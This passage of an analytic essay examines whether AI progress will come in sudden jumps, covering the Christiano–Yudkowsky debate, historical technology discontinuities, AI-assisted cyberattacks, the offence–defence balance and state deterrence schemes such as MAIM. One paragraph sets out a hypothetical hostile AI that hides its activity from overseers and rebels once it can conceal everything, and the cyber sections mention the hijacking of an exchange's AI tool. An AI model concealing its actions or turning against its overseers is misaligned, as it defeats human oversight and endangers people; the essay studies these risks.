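Steady acceleration would leave governments little time to respond, but they could see it coming. A jump above the earlier trend would give them less warning. People often confuse jumps with fast but smooth progress, or with progress that looks sudden only because outsiders see finished products and not the work between them.

### Steep slopes and release dates

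Progress can be very fast without a sudden jump. *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, a review of an earlier forecast by Davidson, compares such progress to Mount Everest, which is steep even though no point on its face is much higher than the point a millimetre away. In the forecast, AI improves without a jump but takes only about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs (weighted by economic value) to all of them, and becomes significantly superhuman within another year.

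Release schedules can make smooth progress look like a series of jumps. Suppose a company releases a model every four months, so that each release brings four months of progress. If research becomes ten times as fast and the schedule stays the same, each release brings 40 months of progress at the old pace. Staff who use a new internal version every week see steady progress, with each week bringing what used to take ten. A regulator who sees only the releases sees AI advance by more than three years at once. Monthly reports on internal models would reduce each step to ten months of progress at the old pace.

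Smooth AI progress can also look sudden in economic statistics. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* divides the economy into a part driven by AI and everything else. If the AI part starts at 0.1% of the size of the rest and doubles every year while the rest stays the same size, it adds only about 3% to total output in the sixth year but 34% in the tenth.

### Does a slightly worse version come first?

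In *Takeoff speeds*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2018) made the best-known case against jumps. He argued that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself. A slightly worse version of a very powerful AI would be almost as useful, so someone would build it first and make money from it. The world would already be changing quickly when someone built an AI that could take it over. As a test, he predicted that world output would double within some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. AI Impacts, a research group, checked whether past growth had followed the same pattern and found two apparent exceptions, one of them between 4000 and 3000 BC. Estimates of output that far back are little more than guesses, so this isn't strong evidence against him.

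Yudkowsky criticized the essay in September 2021, in a written debate with Christiano that followed his conversations with Ngo. He agreed that earlier versions almost always exist, but denied that they have nearly as much effect. He argued that a design with 95% of the right parts may achieve almost nothing until someone adds the last part.

| Yudkowsky's example | Why he thought it mattered | Christiano's answer |
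|---|---|---|
| Humans and chimpanzees | Chimpanzees have most of the same brain machinery but nothing like a tenth of the impact | Evolution wasn't selecting for technology, whereas AI developers aim directly at usefulness |
| AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program | It contained little new technology but broke the trend in Go | A large laboratory had entered a field in which single programmers used to set the records |
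| AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins | It shocked specialists who had already seen the first AlphaFold | Its economic value was probably small |

Christiano expected the leading AI projects to differ from Go because companies would already have spent enormous sums on them and found the easy improvements. That is a reasonable answer to the AlphaGo example, but the chimpanzee example is harder to dismiss. It shows that a fairly small change to a brain can make it useful for a huge range of new tasks, whatever evolution was selecting for. Nobody knows whether AI developers still have a similar change to find.

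Yudkowsky also compared self-improving AI to a nuclear pile, in which each generation of neutrons produces the next. If 1,000 neutrons lead to 999 new ones, the reaction dies out, and if they lead to 1,001, it grows. After 10,000 generations, a million neutrons would become about 45 in the first case and about 22 billion in the second.

The change is sudden because each generation takes a tiny fraction of a second. At 0.1% growth per generation, doubling takes about 690 generations. If each generation were an AI model that took three months to build, doubling would take more than 170 years. Crossing the threshold causes abrupt change only if generations are very short or each one brings a large gain. Christiano's general reply was similar. He thought that if one system could improve itself explosively in a day, an earlier one could have done it in a month.

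Christiano's argument is weaker when it comes to how AI systems behave. Yudkowsky pointed out that a hostile AI would wait if it could hide only 95% of what it was doing, but might act once it could hide everything. Its behaviour could therefore change overnight even if its ability to hide improved smoothly. Christiano's reasoning relies on people wanting to build and sell a slightly worse version of a technology, and that incentive doesn't apply to an AI rebellion.

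### How the predictions have done

Christiano and Yudkowsky had trouble finding anything to bet on, because they expected similar things until close to the end. But they disagreed about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) gave AI an 8% chance of winning a gold medal by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. OpenAI announced a gold-medal result in July 2025 (reproduced in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*), and Christiano later confirmed that the prediction had come true.

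Yudkowsky had given the event twice the probability that Christiano had, so by the simplest rule, someone who had trusted them equally would now trust Yudkowsky twice as much. Christiano thought this too strong, since neither had given the question much thought. He had said in advance that a gold medal would raise his probability of a very abrupt takeoff from about 30% to 50%. But he also said that the bet revealed little about whether progress is smooth in crowded fields, since few people had invested in AI that proves theorems. Christiano was wrong about the date, but slightly worse AI did come first, reaching the silver-medal standard in July 2024, a year before the gold.

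Christiano's business forecasts had mixed results. He expected Codex, OpenAI's early coding model, to earn less than $10 million a year at first and then double its revenue annually. Yudkowsky said he wouldn't be surprised if it stagnated for five years or leapt ahead within two. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. These figures cover whole companies, so they don't test the Codex forecast directly. Revenue grew much faster than a yearly doubling, but the growth built up over several years, which is closer to Christiano's picture than to a product that goes from worthless to indispensable.

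Christiano also expected competitors to reduce the chipmaker Nvidia's large markup. Instead, Nvidia became the world's most valuable company, which suggests that competition may not quickly erase a technical lead. The main prediction, about the doubling of world output, remains untested.

### How often technologies jump

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, expanded until 2020) examined how common sudden jumps are in technology generally. The researchers collected records for 38 trends, such as the height of buildings and the speed of crossing the Atlantic. They measured each jump by how many years it put a trend ahead of its earlier rate of progress. For example, if a trend rises by 2 units a year and then gains 200 units in five years, it has made 100 years of progress in five, so it is 95 years ahead.

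*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports ten events that clearly put at least one trend more than a century ahead. About a third of the trends had such a jump, and these jumps accounted for 14% of all progress. On average, each trend had a 0.1% chance of such a jump each year, or about 1% per decade. Across 50 unrelated trends, the chance of at least one jump in a decade would be about 40%.

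The group looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so the share of trends with one is best read as an upper limit. The forum post *A prior for technological discontinuities* estimated that about four of the 50 technologies on its list would have a jump this large and clear. Its author suspected that even this was too high.

Some of the causes could apply to AI:

- Before 1919, aeroplanes were getting faster but couldn't fly far enough to cross the Atlantic. Once their range was long enough, years of gains in speed showed up in the record at once, and the crossing became about four times as fast as by the best liner.
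- Nuclear weapons used a new source of energy. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half as powerful as TNT to twice as powerful, weight for weight. The first atomic bombs were about 4,500 times as powerful.
- The steamship *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, mainly because its designer thought it would be a good idea. It lost money for years.

The aeroplane example illustrates Yudkowsky's idea of a missing piece. Similarly, an AI that was excellent at coding and experiments but couldn't choose research projects might add little by itself. If it then learned to choose them well, all its other skills would become useful at once.

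Neither of the two AI trends in the study had a jump of ten years or more. Chess programs improved steadily from 1984 to 2018, and AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system, was at most a few years ahead of the trend. But ten years is a very demanding standard for a field that changes this quickly. A ten-year jump would be like GPT-6 appearing in 2016, and a much smaller one could still disrupt a government's plans.

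Changes in the speed of progress may matter more than isolated jumps. Fifteen of the trends changed speed sharply at least once, and in fourteen of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. The record temperature for superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance, rose by 0.4 degrees a year before a discovery in 1987 and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. AI progress has also changed speed at least once. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its capability index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024.

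### Claude Mythos Preview

The best recent candidate for a jump is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 and released only to selected partners. On Anthropic's version of the capability index, earlier models' scores had risen in a nearly straight line. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates from the company's graph that Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 153 in February and Mythos Preview about 161 two months later. At the earlier rate of 15.7 points a year, that eight-point gain would have taken about six months.

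The size of the jump depends on how one measures it. Anthropic compared the slopes before and after three dates and found that progress had become between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast. The title of the essay *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* comes from the steepest of these lines. Revised figures quoted in the discussion beneath the essay put the model 5.8 points above a line that rises 13.6 points a year.

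| Measure | How far ahead of the earlier trend |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index, read off the graph | About 4 months |
| Anthropic's index, steepest line | Between 6 and 7 months |
| Anthropic's index, revised figures | About 5 months |
| Epoch AI's cybersecurity index | About 7 months (90% interval 3 to 13) |
| Anthropic's scores converted to Epoch AI's public scale | Roughly on trend |

(The first two rows assume that Opus 4.6 was on trend.)

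The last row can be consistent with the others because the public scale compares Anthropic with all its competitors. Anthropic had been behind them on this scale, so the same rise could be a jump for the company but only let it catch up with the field. The choice of benchmarks also matters. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's index contains more coding and long tasks, while Epoch AI's gives more weight to mathematics. Anthropic named benchmark selection as its greatest uncertainty, and few of its tests were hard enough to measure the new model precisely.

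The cybersecurity result is the strongest evidence of a real jump, because Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks from many organisations. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) finds a clear advance in writing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a known flaw. The advance in finding flaws is less certain. Reports of serious flaws rose steeply after the release, but Anthropic had also offered its partners up to $100 million in free use, which may explain part of the rise. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked program that other AI tools had already examined, confirmed one minor flaw among the model's findings and rejected four as false alarms. Earlier AI tools therefore seem to have been only slightly worse at finding flaws, as Christiano would expect, but they were much worse at exploiting them. Opus 4.6 exploited a set of flaws in the Firefox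 browser only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded very reliably in a later test based on those flaws.

Todd thinks the most likely explanations are chance, catching up and an unusually large increase in training compute. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use, which suggests it is about five times as large. An outside researcher guessed that Anthropic had used about 10^27 operations to train it, but Kaplan later disclosed that outsiders usually guessed too high, so this figure is doubtful. If size was the cause, Anthropic couldn't repeat the gain every two months.

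Anthropic interviewed the people involved and attributed the fast progress to advances they had made without significant help from the AI models of the time. It kept the details secret but gave more of them to outside reviewers. *My picture of the present in AI* estimated that AI made overall progress at most 1.2 times as fast. At that rate, two months would produce about 2.4 months' worth of progress, far short of six, which supports Anthropic's conclusion. Staff reported that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, but they didn't have it while building it. Anthropic also looked into several early claims that the model had made major discoveries by itself and found them overstated.

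So people can produce a jump without an intelligence explosion. This gives some support to Yudkowsky's view, though a jump of a few months is far smaller than the ones he had in mind.

Opus 4.7, announced nine days after Mythos Preview, was only one point above the old trend line, and Anthropic (2026) found that Opus 4.8 didn't surpass Mythos Preview either. Both probably belong to a smaller class of model, so this is weak evidence that progress returned to the old trend. METR's October estimate, which includes newer internal models, puts Anthropic's progress at about twice its earlier pace. Most plausibly, there was a modest jump at the start of a faster trend, a combination Grace found in many other technologies.

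A jump equal to five months of progress at the old pace would hardly change the length of the human-level stage. If research were running ten times as fast, it would make the same gain in about two weeks anyway.

### Theorems that fall overnight

A mathematical discovery can look like a jump even when the ability behind it has improved gradually, because a conjecture is either open or settled. For example, computer scientists might assume for decades that a certain problem needs about n^2 steps for a list of n numbers, until an AI system finds a method that needs only n^1.999.

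For theorists, the assumption has gone from standing to false in a day. For a programmer, almost nothing has changed. Ignoring constant factors, the saving on a list of a million numbers is:

1,000,000^0.001 ≈ 1.014

That is about 1.4%. Olympiad medals also have thresholds. A system one mark short of gold gets silver, so a small improvement can change the headline.

Chess shows how a smooth trend can produce a sudden event. A computer first beat the reigning world champion in a match in 1997, but the computer ratings that AI Impacts studied rose steadily before and after that match.

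A list of solved conjectures therefore can't show whether mathematical ability has jumped. A better test would be to give successive models the same few hundred open problems of varying difficulty. If ability rises smoothly, the number solved should rise fairly smoothly too, even though each solution comes suddenly.

### Would millions of attempts smooth progress out?

A large automated workforce might make rare discoveries so common that they no longer looked like jumps. This could happen to a kind of breakthrough that now occurs once every five years on average, if the chance of one rises in proportion to the number of independent attempts.

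| Attempts compared with today | Breakthroughs expected per year | Typical variation from year to year |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 0.2 | Usually none, occasionally one |
| 50 times as many | 10 | About 3, or 32% |
| 1,000 times as many | 200 | About 14, or 7% |

With 200 breakthroughs a year, progress would be very fast but fairly even, provided no single breakthrough is worth more than the rest combined. One discovery on the scale of nuclear fission would still cause a jump, and more attempts would only make it happen sooner.

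Broader measures also don't always smooth out jumps. Grace expected the top speed of one make of car to be more erratic than the top speed of all vehicles, but noticed cases where the opposite was true. Rockets improved steadily without affecting the overall record until they overtook everything else, and then the record suddenly began to climb much faster. Similarly, AI systems could improve for years at choosing research projects without affecting the pace of research, then suddenly speed it up once they became better than the people who had been choosing.

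Copies of one model share blind spots, so their attempts at a problem aren't independent. When the developer replaces the model with one that lacks those blind spots, all the copies improve at once, as human researchers don't, and they could solve a backlog of problems within weeks. An automated workforce could therefore make steady progress between upgrades and jump at each one, especially if training a new model still took months.

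## Whether AI helps attackers more than defenders

Fast AI progress would strain institutions less if each new ability helped defenders as much as it helped attackers. The balance seems to differ between computer networks and biology, and it can change within a field as both sides use more AI.

### How the balance can reverse

The offence–defence balance is how easy attacking is compared with defending. Analysts often express it as a ratio of costs. If an invader must spend $3 million to beat $1 million of defences, the balance is 3 to 1. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, object that this treats the ratio as fixed, when it may depend on how much both sides invest. For example, a wall along half a border gives little protection because an army can go round it, so doubling the wall's length much more than doubles the protection it gives.

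They apply the same reasoning to software. Suppose a program has ten flaws that nobody has found yet. An attacker and a defender search for them separately, and the defender repairs every flaw it finds. The attacker can then use only the flaws that the defender has missed. If N is the total number of flaws, A the number the attacker finds and D the number the defender finds, then on average:

usable flaws = A × (N − D) ÷ N

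| Flaws each side finds (out of 10) | Flaws the attacker can use | Effort the attacker needs to expect one usable flaw, as a share of the defender's |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 111% |
| 2 | 1.6 | 63% |
| 5 | 2.5 | 40% |
| 8 | 1.6 | 63% |
| 9 | 0.9 | 111% |
| 10 | 0 | No amount is enough |

When both sides have found only a few flaws, they have rarely found the same ones, so more searching by both helps the attacker. Once the defender has found more than half, more searching leaves the attacker fewer flaws to use. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling. Putting millions of automated workers on both sides would be like moving down the table, through a dangerous period in the middle.

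The model leaves out two things that could matter a lot. Attackers and defenders who use similar AI tools may find the same flaws, which would help the defender. But programmers keep adding new flaws, and defenders have to find them faster than they appear. Garfinkel and Dafoe concluded that the short-term effect of automated searching was unclear, and that defence would clearly win in the long run only if defenders could find a large majority of the flaws in their systems.

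The balance reverses only where defenders can cover nearly every point that an attacker might use. It doesn't reverse, for example, when a warship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile and each interceptor has an 80% chance of stopping its target. On average, two missiles get through if the enemy fires ten, and twenty if it fires a hundred, even though the ship has also fired ten times as many interceptors.

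### Attacks in autumn 2026

In September, Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers had been releasing fixes at record rates for months, without a comparable rise in attacks. On 3 November, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in cyberattacks in the coming months. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts still hadn't seen attackers exploit more flaws to match the number being found.

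Three weeks later, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Its account helps explain the apparent change. The attackers were using familiar weaknesses that organisations had left open, not newly discovered flaws, and their tools gave them no ability a typical attacker lacked. AI let them search for these weaknesses faster and more thoroughly at low cost. The agency judged that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. The attacks were also easy to detect, though the agency warned that later tools might be stealthier.

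Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reports that Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. That is about 52 a day, up from fewer than seven. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but the count doesn't show how many. One break-in at a supplier could also lead many of its customers to file reports, so the number of separate attacks may have risen less than the number of reports.

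The FBI followed on 5 December with *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), which warned that since at least October, attackers had used AI against organisations around the world, including governments and police. ("Super Intelligence" here means AI. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) explains that an executive order tells the agency to use that term.) The FBI didn't name the government bodies or announce any arrests. The US cybersecurity agency CISA said the same week that it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools.

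These warnings are good evidence that attackers now use AI widely, but they don't measure how much extra harm AI has caused. If criminals used AI for attacks they would have made anyway, the number of AI-assisted attacks would rise even if total losses stayed the same.

The largest theft of the season shows how hard it can be to judge how much AI contributed to an attack. In late October, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). Futurism reported that Binance's investigation found months of preparation, including sham job interviews, and the hijacking of one of Binance's own AI tools. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), the security executive Ori Segal argued that the hijacking was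 the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI.

If Segal is right, the theft is weak evidence about how much AI helps hackers, but it suggests that organisations create new weaknesses when they give AI tools access to important systems. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's terms, adopting AI adds to the total number of flaws, including at firms that adopt it to improve their defences.

The NCSC's judgement that the attacks contained nothing new may also soon be out of date. On 1 December it published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Two AI models had just solved the hardest hacking test built by Britain's AI Security Institute, even though its designers hadn't planted a flaw for them to find, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). A test may have no staff watching for intruders, so solving one doesn't show that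 a model could break into a well-run company. But attackers with models this capable would depend less on their victims' carelessness.

### The same skills in defenders' hands

Defenders have had large successes with the same abilities. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published in November, describes an automated process that finds flaws, confirms that they are real and writes repairs. In one run, it did this for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. Each flaw could let someone with limited access to a computer take full control of it. The run cost $1.2 million at customer prices, or roughly $1,280 per flaw as calculated in Kovacs (2026), *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws*.

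That is very cheap protection for software with so many users. But the agents confirmed the flaws by building working attacks, so an attacker with the same model could have used it to target those users. The attacker might also need only one flaw, at a cost of about $1,280, while the defender wants to find them all. The defender's advantage is that a single repair can protect everyone who installs it, even if an attacker has already found the flaw.

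*OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that about a third of the 948 flaws were already under public discussion. If OpenAI's search was independent of everyone else's, this suggests that others had publicly identified only roughly a third of the flaws of this kind that such a search can find. The true share could be lower, because different searches tend to find the same easy flaws. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, extra searching starts to favour the defender once that share reaches one half. OpenAI's repairs have since moved defenders forward, but OpenAI also found that stronger models discover more flaws, so more remain to be found.

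The wider record for Linux looks similar. TechSpot (2026) reports that developers fixed about 500 security flaws per release for several years. The number jumped to about 1,200 with version 7.0 and nearly 2,000 with version 7.2, according to Linux Pro Magazine's *2,000 Vulnerabilities per Linux Release*. Better searching can cause such a rise even if the code is no worse than before. If defenders were running out of old flaws to find, the number should eventually fall.

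### A repair is not yet protection

In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, a flaw is harmless once the defender has found it. In practice, someone must write a repair, maintainers must check and publish it, and every organisation using the software must test and install it. AI has sped up the early steps much more than the later ones. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), announcing a project to help maintainers of free software, acknowledged that "discovery alone does not protect users" and that many maintainers were already handling more reports with the same limited time. Linux Pro Magazine describes the Linux kernel's developers as overwhelmed.

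Publishing a repair can even increase the danger to people who don't install it, because attackers learn from it that the flaw exists. We can add this to the ten-flaw example by assuming that attackers learn of every flaw defenders repair and can use it against any organisation that hasn't installed the repair.

| Flaws each side finds (out of 10) | Usable against an organisation that installs every repair | Usable if it installs half | Usable if it installs none |
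|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 3.6 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 7.5 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 5.6 | 9.6 |
| 10 | 0 | 5.0 | 10 |

When both sides search harder, the organisation that installs every fix eventually becomes safe, while the one that installs no fixes becomes vulnerable to all ten flaws. The NCSC had earlier forecast almost exactly this, a "digital divide" between systems that keep pace with AI-enabled threats and a large proportion that don't.

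Speed matters as well as coverage. Suppose a hospital takes 30 days to install a repair, and attackers need 20 days from its release to exploit the flaw it fixes. The hospital is exposed for ten days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day and the hospital still takes 30, it is exposed for 29 days. The NCSC now wants organisations to install repairs within hours, according to KBY Technologies. It had already told them to prepare for a surge of urgent updates, as The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’* reported.

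Remedies lag behind threats in software too, and slow organisations often have a good reason for waiting. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argues that defenders "simply cannot put AI to work in the same way attackers can". He points out that attackers get a clear signal when something works, which suits automation, and that a failed attempt usually does them little harm. A defender works on live systems and often can't tell whether an action has helped. A bad update can shut down the service it was meant to protect, so someone has to weigh each change and answer for the result.

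### Which defences are ready

*Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, by the AI Security Institute and the NCSC, lists three uses of AI for defenders, which are at very different stages of development: strengthening systems in advance, detecting and investigating threats, and automating the response to an attack.

| Defence | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Basic security practice | Available now and effective against nearly all the attacks the NCSC has seen, but many organisations neglect it |
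| AI that finds flaws and writes repairs | Works at large scale, with delays in review and installation |
| AI that summarises threat reports for human analysts | Low risk, and one of the places where Chismon suggests organisations start |
| AI that acts by itself on live networks | Not ready for organisations to rely on |

The last of these could do most to close the gap in speed. The NCSC is building a system called Cyber Shield, in which AI agents would find and fix weaknesses across government networks and critical infrastructure. But Chismon says making autonomous defence safe enough to deploy is an unsolved problem. He suggests judging each use by its reach, how much harm it could do, how critical the affected system is, how predictable the action is and whether people can reverse it. By those standards, an agent could soon block a suspicious login on one laptop, while a change to a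 hospital's whole network would still need a person.

The gap could narrow without full autonomy. If AI could test an update on an accurate copy of a hospital's network, the staff might approve it in an hour instead of a month. The main delay would then be deciding whether to trust the test. Human-level systems could also do much of the neglected basic work at organisations that can't afford security staff, though these are often the last to adopt new tools.

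### Why biology is harder to defend

Defenders have a harder time keeping up with attackers in biology than in computer security, because viruses spread on their own, while vaccines are delivered slowly and can't be installed over the internet like software patches. Chan and colleagues point out that the order of advances also matters, since models with dangerous biological knowledge might arrive before developers have adequate safeguards against misuse.

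Faster vaccine design might save little time in a pandemic. Moderna settled on the design of its Covid vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, so an even faster design stage would have saved only days. American regulators didn't authorise the vaccine until December, and most of the time in between went on trials and preparing to manufacture it. AI might shorten some of that work.

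Garfinkel and Dafoe left attacks with pathogens for later research, but their model is still useful here. In it, the advantage shifts to defence once defence covers nearly every possible point of attack. Vaccines can't easily provide that coverage, because each protects against one disease or a few related ones, and nobody can vaccinate everyone against diseases that don't yet exist. Cleaner indoor air, good masks and early detection come closer, but someone has to pay for them and put them in place before an outbreak.

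Attackers face physical obstacles too. Building a biological weapon takes materials, laboratory skill and time, and advice from an AI system doesn't supply all of these. This makes attacks rarer than they would be if knowledge were enough, but the asymmetry remains because an attacker has to succeed only once, and the defender may then have to protect billions of people.

### What open-weight models change

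Abilities spread beyond the company that first develops them. The May 2026 estimate of a four-month gap between the best open and closed models suggests how long defenders have to prepare. OpenAI described its Linux results in early November. If the gap applied to hacking skills, an open-weight model might match those results by about March 2027, and the fixes would need to be installed on people's computers by then. The gap for particular skills could be longer or shorter, and OpenAI hadn't released its cyber model.

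Developers of open models can try to leave out dangerous skills. The Chinese company Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, 2026). This reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor had scored 33%, so about five sixths of the improvement remained, probably because general skill at programming and problem-solving carries over to hacking. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and by 3 December the model led all open-weight models on one independent index, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). People who download the weights can train the model further and may be able to restore some of what Moonshot left out.

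This spread may create more attackers. The NCSC names cheap, capable open models as one reason for the autumn's rise. But the agency also blames resellers who illegally provide access to models through the developers' own services, so keeping every model closed would make misuse harder but would not end it. According to a commentary from RUSI, a British defence think tank, the hacking skill of Claude Mythos Preview belongs to a class of capability that is likely to spread. The commentary also cites a Chinese security company's report of significant progress on its own system.

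Open-weight models may also create more defenders. TechSpot reports that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, recently helped uncover more than 1,000 critical flaws in major free software projects. A small firm or a government can also run an open-weight model on its own computers without sending private code to a foreign company. RUSI argues that if both sides have comparable tools for finding flaws, the advantage will move to whatever people can still do better than AI, such as recruiting insiders. The sham job interviews before the Binance theft would fit that pattern.

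Both readings can be right about different victims. Wide access helps people who maintain shared software, as well as organisations that install repairs quickly, but it exposes organisations that don't. The argument that wide access helps defenders is much weaker in biology, where a thousand more people with a capable model could suggest a thousand vaccines but couldn't manufacture or test them. A developer could try to remove dangerous biological knowledge from a model that is good at repairing software, then release it. Kimi's scores suggest that removing training material may only weaken a skill, though the result might be different for biology, which depends less on the programming ability that developers want to keep.

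## Rivalry, first strikes and seizures of power

A government with good defences against hackers and epidemics could still fear a rival's AI research. When research speeds up, a short lead can grow into a very long one, and a state that is behind may not want to wait to see how the leader uses its advantage. Within a country, the few people who control an automated workforce might no longer need much help to seize power.

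### What a six-month lead is worth

Suppose two developers follow the same path, with one six months behind the other. The leader fully automates its research and starts to progress ten times as fast. The rival continues at the old pace until it reaches the same point six months later, then speeds up too.

| Months since the leader automated its research | How far behind the rival is, in progress at the old pace |
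|---|---|
| 0 | 6 months |
| 1 | 15 months |
| 3 | 33 months |
| 6 | 60 months |
| 12 | 60 months |

The rival is only ever six months behind on the calendar, but it ends up behind by five years of old-style progress.

The leader has a strong reason to press on, since a six-month pause at the start would let the rival catch up. Pausing later is no easier, because once the rival has automated its research, it can cover those five years of progress in six months. The much larger lead therefore still allows only a six-month pause. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states that each choose to race or pause, and contrasts a front-runner, which may pause from a position of strength, with a laggard, which is tempted to cut corners. In this example, the front-runner's position is weaker than its lead suggests.

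The rival has a reason to act early, because its relative position gets worse every week until it automates too. Chan and colleagues warn that a state could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one this way, for instance in cyberspace, and that rivals who foresee this might strike first or threaten to.

A rival that stole the leader's model in the sixth month would close most of the gap overnight, though it would still need enough chips to run as many copies. Stealing is also much less dangerous than bombing. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the American security think tank CNAS, recommends that the United States prepare to steal or reverse-engineer human-level AI if China builds it first. But a leader that expects theft will isolate its project, and outsiders will then know less about what it is doing. They might miss a real acceleration, or attack because they wrongly believe one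 has happened.

The leader would also have to turn its software into military power. CNAS argues that this wouldn't happen automatically, because the AI would have to do specific valuable tasks more cheaply than the alternatives. New missiles would still take years to build, while a cyberweapon could be ready the same day. Sudden defeat is therefore most plausible if a cyberattack could disable an opponent's nuclear forces, and much less plausible if winning a war still takes factories and trained crews.

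### Mutual assured AI malfunction

The best-known plan for managing these fears came from Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), they predicted that states would sabotage any AI project that threatened their survival, and proposed to turn this into a system of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. The argument runs as follows:

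1. A state with sole control of a superintelligence could dominate every other state, and might even neutralise their nuclear weapons.
2. A state that built one and lost control of it could destroy everyone, so its rivals are in danger either way.
3. Rivals can interfere. Advanced AI needs huge data centres that are hard to hide or bury, most laboratories have weak security, and chip supply chains are fragile.
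4. They would start with covert sabotage of training runs and, if that failed, move on to open cyberattacks, physical strikes and eventually attacks on other targets.
5. Each state expects this, so none makes an open bid for a monopoly on superintelligence.

The main proposed red line is fully autonomous AI research, called an "intelligence recursion". This puts the most dangerous confrontation in the human-level stage, because a state might attack when its rival had millions of automated researchers but no superintelligence.

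The name recalls mutual assured destruction, under which neither nuclear power attacks because the other could still retaliate. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for this. If π is the chance that a first strike destroys the enemy's ability to retaliate, then:

smallest gain that justifies striking = (cost of striking + (1 − π) × damage from retaliation) ÷ π

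Suppose a first strike does 1 unit of damage to the state that launches it, and retaliation would do 100 more. With a 50% chance of disarming its enemy, the state must gain at least 102 units from a successful strike to make the attempt worthwhile. With a 10% chance, it must gain at least 910. Submarines that can survive an attack keep the chance of disarming the enemy low, which makes waiting safe.

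In the same model, waiting isn't safe in an AI race, because the leader either keeps control of its AI and dominates the loser too completely for it to retaliate, or loses control and ruins them both. This result depends on the domination being complete. If CNAS is right that AI turns into power slowly, the loser would still have its submarines, and deterrence would mostly hold.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that critics make too much of the nuclear comparison. MAIM relies on stopping a project before it succeeds, as the United States has tried to do with Iran's nuclear programme, and doesn't require retaliation. It also only needs to work for some years, until states can set up something more stable.

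### Would anyone see the line?

David Abecassis tests the plan against seven conditions for successful deterrence in *Refining MAIM* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. He finds that the plan's greatest weakness is its red line, fully automated research. That is about the latest point at which a rival could respond, and a developer can approach it gradually, automating a little more each month, so that no single step seems to justify an attack. Hendrycks and his co-authors want states to use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, but a state may need inspections before it can make a convincing threat.

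Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put months or years between full automation and superintelligence, which leaves time to act. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need an exact threshold. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response. They haven't said exactly how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival has tested the threshold by taking down the US power grid.

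The comparison with the power grid is imperfect because everyone would notice a national blackout, whereas full automation of research might look from outside like an ordinary month at a data centre. Even with access to Anthropic's internal data, METR could only give a wide range for how much the company had sped up. A foreign spy agency would have to judge a similar question with less evidence and much more at stake. It might also have little time, since in many of Davidson and Houlden's simulations years of progress took only a few months.

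### Would sabotage work?

Abecassis doubts that sabotage could do more than delay a project. Developers watch their training runs closely and can go back to a saved copy. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium-enrichment machines, probably affected only 11% of the machines it could have reached, and AI chips are spread across more sites and owners. In the tabletop exercises Abecassis has seen, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, but even physical strikes never stopped development.

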